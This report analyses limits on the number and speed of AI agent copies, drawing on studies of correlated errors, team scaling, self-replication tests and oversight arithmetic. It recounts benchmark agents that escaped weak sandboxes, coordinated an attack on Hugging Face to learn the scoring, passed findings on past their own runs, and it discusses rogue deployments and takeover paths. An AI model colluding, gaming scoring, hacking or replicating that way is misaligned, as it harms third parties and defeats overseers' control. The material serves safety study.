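Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested how much combining the answers of many copies reduces error. They used 15 open-weight models and 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate. Teams of 30 copies reduced the error of a single copy by a median of 1.7% and at most 5.4%. If the copies had not tended to err in the same direction on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

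The copies were not influencing one another, since they answered separately. But each model had a typical error on each question, and all its copies shared it. Averaging removes the random scatter around that error and leaves the error itself. A standard formula from survey statistics converts N overlapping opinions into an equivalent number of independent ones:

independent opinions = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

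Here ρ is the share of the variation in errors that all copies have in common. It was about 0.906 for the typical model, which means that either 30 or 700 copies are equivalent to 1.1 independent opinions. The total cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, however many copies take part.

After three rounds of discussion in which copies saw each other's answers, their estimates were 93% less spread out, but their shared error was unchanged. An earlier paper, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), found that contact can also reduce useful variety. On maths problems with open-ended answers, 30 copies of a small model that revised their work without seeing each other's answers produced about as much variety as six independent agents. When they could see each other's answers, they produced only as much as 1.8 independent agents. Keeping copies apart may therefore make repeated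 tries more productive, although it prevents them from sharing work.

Most of the models in these experiments were far smaller than the leading ones, so the exact figures may not carry over, though the basic problem probably does. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models also tend to make the same errors, and that the overlap is larger among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Mixing models still helped a little in the estimation experiment, where mixed teams of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of one model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

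This both helps and hinders control. A company that runs 1,000 copies gains much less insight than it would from 1,000 independent minds. But a situation that leads one copy to misbehave will probably lead many others to do the same, whereas a manager with 1,000 employees can usually count on some of them to object.

### Dividing the work

Copies with the same blind spots can still save time by working on different parts of a job. The most thorough experiment on this is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Google and MIT. It compared single agents with small teams on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and tested 260 combinations of model, task set and type of team.

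There were four types of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results without comparing them. In the second, a coordinating agent handed out the work and checked it. In the third, the agents discussed the task with each other, and the fourth combined a coordinator with discussion. Each team had the same computing budget as a single agent, so each team member could take fewer steps.

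| Task | Success of a single agent | Best type of team, relative change | Worst type of team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read company filings while another follows regulatory news and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator combines their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft can't be usefully divided this way, since a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and makes the item. A team given this task assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so it used most of its budget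 on messages between agents.

Averaged over all tasks and types of team, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. The number of agents had no statistically significant effect on its own. Extra agents helped mostly on tasks where a single agent succeeded less than about 45% of the time. They should therefore help less as models get better at a given task. But people will also give better models harder tasks, where success rates are low again.

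The experiment used teams of at most four agents, so its results are weak evidence about how a thousand would perform. It also kept the computing budget fixed, so the results show how best to divide that budget and may understate what a company gains when it adds both copies and computing power.

Studies of slightly larger teams also found mixed results. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) tested teams of one, three, five and seven agents that kept a memory from one research task to the next. Larger teams generally did better but cost more, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5, teams of five overtook teams of seven after about the fifth task. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), teams of six GPT-4.1 agents had more novel but less useful ideas than teams of three, and the overall creativity score hardly changed. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*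 (2026) cites several earlier studies in which the gains from adding agents levelled off or turned into losses.

### A search by 950 agents

Searching a database is among the easiest kinds of work to divide. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Its layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. About 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, according to *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). In early October the system's function was still unknown.

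If all the agents worked the whole time, the search took about 20,000 hours of agent time. A single copy would have needed more than two years, ten copies about 12 weeks, and 100 copies just over eight days. On work like this, a cap on copies delays the result without preventing it. A company-wide cap would have to be extremely low to matter, because the search used only a tiny share of the copies that Anthropic can run. A limit on copies per project would restrict such a search more directly.

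How much the agents contributed is in dispute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told reporters that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Hunt reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

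The public evidence doesn't settle this disagreement, which affects what we can conclude about copies from the case. If scientists told the agents roughly where to look, the 950 copies mainly carried out a human idea faster. If the agents chose the direction themselves, the case is better evidence that a large group of copies can do original research with little supervision.

### The attack on Hugging Face

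In July 2026 a much larger group of agents at OpenAI worked together without permission. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well they can attack software. On 8 July it launched tens of thousands of agents running several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal one. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in its own sandbox, and each had a token budget.

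The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

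The sandboxes were not fully isolated from each other, and some agents came into contact. Within a few hours, more than 50 of them had exchanged over 1,000 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to its servers on 11 July. Their main aim was to learn how the benchmark scored their work.

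OpenAI did not notice any of this at the time. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and that OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July.

OpenAI started the agents itself, so none of them had to get round a limit on copies. It launched further sets on 10 and 11 July, and many of the new agents joined the group soon after they started. The number of agents probably mattered, consistent with the formula for repeated tries. Only a small percentage of the agents made contact, so a test with 100 agents might have produced a handful of messages or none. Once a few had made contact, the others no longer needed to discover anything for themselves.

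Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. One agent took on a coordinating role and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents also duplicated work and came into conflict, as in the laboratory experiments on teams, but this did not stop the group.

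Of the 533 agents in contact with the group during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the activity was unethical and outside their task. The risk of running many copies of only a few models is that nearly all of them may respond to the same situation in the same way, as these agents did.

### What the limits did

By the morning of 12 July many agents' runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators that the investigators identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. One Useful Thing, the newsletter of the business professor Ethan Mollick, suggests that the agents may have used up their token budgets. If so, the budgets limited the attack by accident, since nobody at OpenAI was trying to stop one. The investigators think that a lack of useful results also contributed to the drop, and Hugging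 Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

One weakness of the budgets was that some were very large. According to Forlini, OpenAI gave some agents far more tokens for reasoning than its public products allow, and found that the worst behaviour occurred when agents had a large budget and a task that might be impossible. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among the hardest 22%. Smaller budgets would have ended more of these runs early, but would also have cut off honest attempts at difficult problems.

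Capping each copy's budget also did not limit what the group knew. Agents left their findings where later agents could use them, so the work continued after the copies that had started it were gone. Some agents arranged for information to reach the group after their own runs had ended. A company's project can suffer badly when the people who understand it leave, but here the new agents had the same weights as many of the agents they replaced and could read what those agents had written, so they needed little time to catch up.

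Agents with few tokens left also had less to lose. Coordinators looked for them and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would inform the other agents. Limits on copies and tokens would have worked better if OpenAI had applied them to the whole group, by stopping new launches and deleting what earlier agents had left behind.

Deleting the findings would not have been enough without better isolation. One Useful Thing reports that agents made contact with each other during tests in May. OpenAI reportedly erased their exchanges while dealing with another problem, without understanding what they were. When testing resumed in July, new agents started from nothing and made contact in much the same way.

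### How close it came to a takeover

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity after the investigation, considered the incident a very large step. The best-known cases of cheating six months earlier had involved single agents that altered a test or looked up an answer. Cotra felt that the attack was more than half the way from those cases to a full AI takeover, in which the agents would first gain control of the AI company itself.

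The argument is based on several things having grown at once, including the number of agents, their cooperation, the length of their projects and their willingness to deceive. After another jump of the same size, agents might set up a hidden group of copies that keeps running inside the company. Cotra expected agents to be capable of this within about six months. The group could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed over more of its work to agents. Any takeover would come later. Cotra also pointed out that the agents in July made little effort to hide from people because they were focused on the automated scoring, and that a future group might leave less evidence.

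Other people replied that the isolation had never been strict. One asked why OpenAI had not run the tests on machines with no connection to the internet or to each other. On this view, the incident is better evidence of a badly prepared test than of a new ability in AI agents. The agents were also running without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products, and their tasks called for hacking.

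The reply explains convincingly how the incident began. Complete separation would have been feasible for a benchmark, and it would have prevented the agents from finding one another, whatever their inclinations. But the reply is a weaker answer to Cotra, who is concerned with how the agents behaved once they were in contact. Faulty sandboxes do not explain why so many agents joined an attack they recognised as wrong.

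The reply also works better for tests than for ordinary use. A coding agent often needs the internet, and agents that divide a job have to exchange results. OpenAI trains its agents to communicate and, Forlini reports, does not consider communication a problem in itself. A company that wants the benefits of a large team therefore has to allow some of the contact that made the attack possible, and rely more on limiting how many agents can join and what they can access.

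## Copies that nobody has authorised

A developer's cap on copies applies to people who run the model on the developer's terms. It has no effect on someone who runs published or stolen weights on other machines. An agent may also set up copies of itself without being asked to, which is called self-replication. In 2023 Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, warned that limiting a system's capabilities may become much harder once it can copy itself and adapt to what it encounters.

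### What an unauthorised copy needs

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) divided self-replication into four parts for a 2025 set of 86 tests. An agent has to obtain resources such as computing power, get the model's weights, start a copy on the new hardware and keep it running there for a long time. People who run a model without its owner's consent need much the same things, but some of these are far easier to get than others.

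| | Published weights | Stolen weights | Self-replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone can download them | The thief has to defeat the developer's security | The agent has to copy its own weights or use an open-weight model |
| Hardware | One chip for a small model | Dozens of chips for the largest models | Machines that the agent rents or takes over |
| Money | From $1 to $2 an hour | Roughly $160 to $250 an hour for the largest models | Rent, unless the agent takes machines over |
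| Staying in operation | Easy for a user who breaks no law | The thief has to avoid the developer and the police | The agent has to avoid the machines' owners |

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation Palisade Research, gives the lowest prices. The researchers ran an open-weight model with 27 billion weights on a single Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100. The largest models need far more hardware. Some may have more than 5 trillion weights, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). At one byte per weight, a model with 5 trillion weights takes up 5 terabytes and needs the memory of 63 H100 chips just to hold its weights. Palisade puts the rent of an H100 at $2.50 to $4 an hour, so the 63 chips would cost $1.4 to $2.2 million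 a year.

A government or a large criminal group could pay that, and the same chips could serve many copies at once. The hard part for a thief is therefore probably getting the weights. A thief who posted them online would make the model open-weight.

The hardest step for a self-replicating agent has changed. In 2025 AISI found that models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to set up copies on new hardware and keep access to it. By 2026 the best model in Palisade's tests set up a working copy in most attempts. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle is now finding poorly protected machines that have suitable chips and are reachable over the internet. Keeping access to those machines may be just as hard, since their owners can wipe them or switch them off.

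### Why nobody can recall published weights

When a customer uses a model through its developer, every request goes to machines that the developer controls, so the developer can refuse the request, close the account or withdraw the model. A downloaded model is a file on somebody else's disk. It runs without contacting the developer and keeps working even if the developer later decides to withdraw it.

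The developer can remove the weights from its website and ask others to do the same. This makes new downloads harder, but existing copies still work, and anyone who has one can pass it on. Nobody has a list of everyone with a copy, so the developer can't contact them all as a car maker can contact registered owners in a recall. A new licence would restrain only people willing to follow it. Releasing a safer version doesn't solve the problem either, because users can keep running the old one.

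Safeguards inside the model don't solve the problem either. Air and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can remove safety training by training the model a little further. In their tests, the open-weight models often refused to take part, but not consistently.

Copies of an open-weight model are technically authorised, since the developer has given everyone permission to run them, but nobody has authority over their total number. That number can also grow for years after the release as the model gets cheaper to run. The model's abilities do not improve as quickly, so it falls behind the newer models that defenders can use. A release is therefore most worrying when the model can already do something dangerous that defenders cannot counter.

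### Palisade's test on deliberately vulnerable machines

Palisade's study, published in May 2026, tested whether agents could break into another machine and install a working model there. Each target had a single weakness, planted by the researchers, and none of the defences a company would normally have. The researchers told the agents which machine to attack and instructed them to make the copy.

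| Model | Released | Runs in which the model refused | Success in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 42 of 127 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 46 of 82 | 33% |

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse, or about 72% of all runs, including refusals. The Claude and GPT agents installed copies of an open-weight Qwen model rather than of themselves, because Palisade used them through their developers' servers, where they had no access to their own weights. Anthropic could have stopped Opus by closing Palisade's account, but this would not have removed the Qwen copies already running.

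The open-weight models copied their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B, which ran on one A100, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, as high a rate as GPT-5.4's. In a separate demonstration, it spread from one machine to three others in turn, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. A larger Qwen model's success rate fell with each generation, from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

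These figures measure ability, not whether an agent would try this unprompted. Air and colleagues note that AISI had reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests by the end of 2025. They also cite a study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a computing cluster and their work came under pressure. The tendency seems to depend heavily on the situation, so a lack of attempts in one set of tests gives limited reassurance about another.

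AI companies have nonetheless reduced the role of self-replication in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy originally listed it among the thresholds for adopting stronger safeguards. The company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from that list in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release. Meanwhile, AISI's measure of the ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

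### Anthropic's test on cheap devices

An agent that needs a data-centre chip can spread only to machines that have one. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an Anthropic study published on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether an agent could use household devices instead. They found that a model with 9 billion weights could get a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

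The researchers also divided a model with 26 billion weights among 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each. The model generated 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 typically used on an hour-long software task would take three days to a month.

A third experiment, run behind a firewall, tested the complete process on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman found that stronger models could also complete the process, while models with up to 30 billion weights managed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

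*Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports that the simulated devices required no login, so the researchers treat the result as an upper limit on success in the real world. GLM-5.2 was too large for the devices and directed the copying from a separate server. As in Palisade's tests of Claude and GPT, the model capable of spreading was different from the one it installed. Switching off the server would probably have stopped the spread, but this would not be true of a small model that could run on the devices and direct the copying itself. The researchers write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

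### From one copy to a thousand

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to be slow, with a doubling time of days. If the number of copies doubles every three days, starting from one, then:

number of copies after t days = 2^(t ÷ 3)

Thirty days contain ten doublings, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024 copies. After 60 days there would be about a million.

The formula assumes that no copy ever stops. Suppose instead that every three days each copy makes one more, and defenders then remove a fixed share of all copies.

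| Share removed every three days | Average number of copies after 30 days |
|---|---|
| None | 1,024 |
| 10% | 357 |
| 25% | 58 |
| 40% | 6 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 60% | 0.1 |

Defenders can eliminate the copies without finding them all at once. The population shrinks until it dies out if the removal rate is above 50%, and it grows slowly enough to leave time for a better response if the rate is just below that. But removal has to start soon. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, and one copy would have become about ten in that time.

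The supply of suitable machines sets another limit. Palisade built a simulator that assumes an endless supply of targets as weak as those in its tests. In the simulation, Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. A real population would slow down as it used up the easy targets. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tested self-spreading agents based on models that fit on a single chip. In 15 seven-day experiments on an isolated and deliberately vulnerable network of 33 machines, copies reached an average of 20.4 machines, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Repairing weaknesses and isolating machines still stopped the spread.

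A large population of copies can also be less capable than its size suggests. If 1,024 copies each ran on 15 television boxes and wrote 0.39 tokens a second, together they would occupy 15,360 boxes and write about 400 tokens a second, as much as eight copies in a data centre. Smaller models might run faster on the same boxes but would be less capable. Such a population could do harm by occupying and attacking devices, but it would add very little to the total thinking AI systems do.

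### How convincing the tests are

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that Anthropic's experiment was "engineered to succeed". Nolan reports that Kurtzer noted that the researchers' own software launched the agents, the agents were told to spread and the target machines required no password. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, made a similar objection to Palisade's work. O'Reilly told The Guardian, in remarks quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, that many of the test environments were like "soft jelly" and that the outcome might look far less frightening on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring.

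The sceptics are right that the success rates do not carry over to ordinary networks. A rate of 81% on machines with one easy, planted weakness is a poor guide to the rate on machines that somebody maintains and watches. It matters less that the agents were told to spread. The results do not show whether agents would spread on their own initiative, but a person with bad intentions could give an agent the same instructions.

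Outside experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about people starting such copies than about AI systems acting alone. That is a reasonable judgement about which danger is closer, but the distinction makes little difference to a cap on copies. The cap fails in both cases, and the copies can continue after the person who started them loses interest or is imprisoned.

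A model's size also makes it harder to copy. The Qwen model that Palisade's agents installed most often takes up about 119 gigabytes. Moving it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take more than two and a half hours, and moving a 5-terabyte model would take over four and a half days. Defenders can look for transfers of that size and for unexplained activity on AI chips. Air and colleagues reply that both are routine wherever people work with AI, and that each copy in their tests took only 30 to 60 minutes. The argument from size is therefore strongest for the largest models, and for networks where nobody has a reason to move such files.

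Small models are easier to move, but they make more mistakes. Saxton, who writes about AI security, ran a model with 1 billion weights on the cheap computer that controls the lights at home and let it operate three devices. It obeyed its rules at first, then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. A model that makes this mistake with three household devices is unlikely to complete a long series of steps on an unfamiliar machine.

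Small models are improving quickly. An open-weight Qwen model with 35 billion parameters failed in all 25 of the Palisade runs it did not refuse, while its successor of the same size succeeded in 4 of 31. These samples are small, but the Claude models' improvement from 6% to 81% in nine months is too large to be chance. Zhou and Freeman estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its historical rate, though they call the timing rough. Earlier copies can also help later ones. In Anthropic's study, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% when later generations could use earlier ones' records.

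Even if that forecast is right, the small model would only have reached the level needed for a simplified test. It would still have to deal with passwords, repairs and owners who want their machines back. Futurism also quotes Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, who warned that people may soon be unable to stop a rogue AI because it could copy itself onto thousands of computers. The tests support his point about copying, since agents can increasingly install working copies on new machines, but they provide much less evidence about whether the copies would survive a determined effort to remove them.

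### Extra copies inside an AI company

An agent inside an AI company already runs where the weights and chips are, and the company pays for the electricity. It may even have permission to start other agents as part of its job. It would therefore avoid most of the difficulties an agent would face in copying itself on the open internet, but it would still have to go unnoticed.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed this danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It used the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored agents. METR then considered whether the agents had the means, the motive and the opportunity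 to start a rogue deployment.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. It assessed how well such a deployment could withstand security and monitoring of different strengths, but did not estimate how many days it would last. The assessment suggests that a serious effort to find and stop the agents would probably have succeeded. METR's later *Progress Report* (2026) described the kind of deployment that the agents could have started as "minimal".

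An agent with a difficult task might start extra copies because they would help it finish, even if it had no wish to escape. METR's finding is a judgement about what was possible, and does not mean that METR discovered a hidden group of agents. The judgement is based on tests, company information and a separate exercise at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* says that a tester in that exercise spent three weeks inside the company playing the part of a malicious Claude.

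Even a fairly large rogue deployment could be hard to see in a company's totals. If OpenAI's chips can run 8 million copies, a thousand extra ones would raise the count by about one part in 8,000, which is far less than the daily variation in demand. A company is more likely to find the extra copies by checking that each running copy belongs to a known project and a named person than by watching total use. A cap on copies also needs such records, because without them it covers only the copies the company already knows about.

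METR disclosed weaknesses in its exercise. Any of the companies could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and could remove private information from the report. METR says it noted removals only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor important to the main assessment, partly to preserve its relations with the companies. These arrangements seem more likely to have hidden bad news than good.

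The finding also describes models from early 2026, which the companies have since replaced with more capable ones. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026. In July, OpenAI took more than a week to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face. That delay is a reason to test how quickly companies notice such groups as well as how well agents can hide.

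## How fast agents run, and what slowing them achieves

How much an agent can do before anyone notices depends partly on how fast it works. Speed can mean how many tokens a copy writes in a second, or how many actions it takes in an hour, such as sending a message or changing a file. Whoever runs the agent can limit both directly. Slowing the pace at which developers release better models is a separate problem, mainly one for laws and agreements.

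### How fast models write and people read

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, writes about 62 tokens a second at its highest-scoring setting and 55 to 69 across its five settings, according to *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. The company measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens a second on its fastest setting. Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second and has a fast mode that is roughly 2.5 times as quick, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

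Small models can be much faster. *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second* describes a Google model with 26 billion weights that uses only 3.8 billion of them at a time. Google acknowledges the model's output is worse than that of the standard Gemma 4. The extra speed also disappears when one machine serves many requests at once, so it is little use to someone running thousands of agents.

People read far more slowly. Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and estimated that adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 5.3 tokens a second.

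| Model | Tokens a second | Compared with a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 | 10 times as fast |
| GPT-6 Astra, fastest setting | 54 | 10 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | 12 times |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 132 | 25 times |
| DiffusionGemma | over 1,000 | about 190 times |

The gap is smaller when an agent spends much of its time waiting for tools. It is larger when the output is code or a technical argument, which people read more slowly than ordinary prose. It may also grow soon, since Dean forecasts 230 tokens a second for early 2027, nearly four times the speed of Claude Fable 5.1.

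### The share of output that people can read

If reviewers read without a break, the share of the agents' output that they can read is:

share read = (reviewers × reading speed) ÷ (copies × output speed)

If 10,000 agents each write 50 tokens a second and 100 reviewers each read 5, the reviewers read 500 of the 500,000 tokens written each second, or 0.1%.

| Change | Reviewers | Copies | Tokens a second per copy | Share read |
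|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.1% |
| A tenth of the speed | 100 | 10,000 | 5 | 1% |
| A tenth of the copies | 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 1% |
| Both | 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 10% |
| Both, with ten times the reviewers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 100% |

Cutting the agents' speed tenfold raises the share as much as cutting the number of copies tenfold, because the formula depends only on speed multiplied by the number of copies. A company that slows its agents and uses the spare chips to run more of them gains nothing by this measure.

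These shares are also based on people reading around the clock. Agents can run 168 hours a week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so a company needs 420 employees to keep 100 people reading at all times. A large AI company could not have people read everything its models produce. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's models produced 19 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. Reading all of them would have taken about 130 million people, each reading for eight hours a day.

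Reviewers can still learn a good deal from a random sample if the problem is common. If 1% of 10,000 runs are going wrong, reviewers have a 10% chance of finding at least one of them by reading ten complete runs, and a 63% chance by reading 100. If only one run in the 10,000 is going wrong, reading 100 runs will miss it 99% of the time.

The attack on Hugging Face in July was the common kind of problem. Even if 60,000 agents were running, a random sample of 100 would have had an 87% chance of including one of the roughly 1,200 that were in contact by 13 July. The chance would have been lower in the first days, when the group was smaller. Someone reading the written reasoning of an agent in the group would probably have recognised the problem.

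### Slower copies or fewer copies

The two cuts have the same effect on the share that people can read, but only slowing the agents gives reviewers more time to stop a harmful action. Suppose an agent writes 30,000 tokens between first considering such an action and carrying it out. This takes ten minutes at 50 tokens a second and 100 minutes at 5 tokens a second. If a reviewer needs half an hour to see a warning, understand it and stop the agent, they can stop only the slow agent in time. Running a tenth as many agents would not help, because each one would still need only ten minutes.

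A reviewer can also follow a slow copy as it works. If an agent writes 50 tokens a second, a reviewer who starts reading when it starts writing will, after an hour, have read only what it wrote in the first six minutes. The reviewer then knows what the agent was planning 54 minutes earlier, and it may be doing something else by now.

Running fewer copies reduces how much work happens in parallel. It leaves fewer agents that might find one another and fewer separate tasks for reviewers to understand. Ten thousand slow agents may each be easy to follow, but 100 reviewers can still follow only 100 at a time.

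The two limits also affect users differently. Running the Claude agents at a tenth of their speed, or running a tenth as many, would have stretched their 21-hour enzyme search to almost nine days. But many tasks need only one agent. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, the model takes an average of 19 minutes per task in the company's tests. Slowing it tenfold would raise that to more than three hours for every user, while a cap on copies would leave it at 19 minutes once a copy became free. Slowing is therefore the more disruptive limit when somebody is waiting for a result, but it is a fairly minor burden for work that can run overnight.

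### Actions per hour

How often an agent acts depends on how much it thinks before each action. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra takes 214 seconds to begin its answer. If it generates 54 tokens a second during that time, it produces more than 11,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers. An agent that thought for this long before every step would take at most 17 steps an hour.

Other systems act much more often. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 19 seconds per response for GPT-6.1-sol at medium effort, which allows about 190 actions an hour. Jev, a decision model that scores a list of possible actions instead of writing out its reasoning, took 0.52 seconds, or about 6,900 actions an hour. A limit on tokens per second would hardly affect a system like Jev, so slowing it requires limiting how often it acts.

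Limiting actions has the opposite weakness, because an agent can keep thinking between actions and may use each one better. Actions also differ enormously in their consequences, and an agent limited to 20 an hour can still delete 20 databases in that hour.

### The StarCraft II experiment

A 2024 experiment tested how delays affect a model's play in a fast game. It used a text version of StarCraft II, in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* had introduced this version and found that most of ten models could beat the game's built-in opponent at level 5. GPT-3.5 Turbo had won about half its games at that level when the game paused until it answered. Without the pauses it won none, so the experimenter switched to the easiest opponent and added further delays.

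| Added delay | Seconds per response | Responses per hour | Games won out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 585 | 10 |
| 100% | 12.3 | 293 | 10 |
| 200% | 18.5 | 195 | 9 |
| 300% | 24.6 | 146 | 7 |
| 400% | 30.8 | 117 | 2 |
| 500% | 36.9 | 98 | 0 |

The model's weights stayed the same, and the quality of its thinking presumably did too. In one lost game, it correctly identified the enemy's small but effective ground force and listed sensible countermeasures. By the time the game carried them out, the attack had moved on.

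The experiment ran ten games per setting, which is enough to show that a sixfold increase in response time was ruinous, but little else. A true win rate of anywhere from 35% to 93% could plausibly produce seven wins out of ten, so the results don't show where the decline begins or how steep it is. GPT-3.5 Turbo was already an old model in 2024, and its opponent was a simple program that reacts almost instantly. The results are therefore weak evidence about how a modern agent would fare against people, who also need time to respond.

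One critic objected that GPT-3.5 Turbo had never learned to play at a speed disadvantage. A slow player who understood the situation would build defences that work without orders and concentrate on long-term strategy. Testing a slowed agent that has not learned to do this therefore underestimates how capable, and how dangerous, it could be. The experimenter replied that future models might realise on their own that they were too slow and change their strategy.

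### Experiments on agents under time pressure

Some later experiments on newer models support the critic. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used three simple games that advanced one step each time the agent had written a set number of tokens. An agent based on DeepSeek's R1 model planned carefully before it acted. Its average score fell from 0.92 out of 1 with 32,000 tokens per step to 0.05 with 4,000. At 50 tokens a second, 4,000 tokens take 80 seconds, so the games were not especially fast by human standards.

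A quicker agent that answered within every step was not affected by time pressure, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder. The researchers then ran a quick model and a careful one side by side and let the quick one read the other's unfinished reasoning. This pair's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 under time pressure. The pair also did best in a test run in real time, where the games advanced once every six minutes. The careful agent alone scored at most 0.12 in that test.

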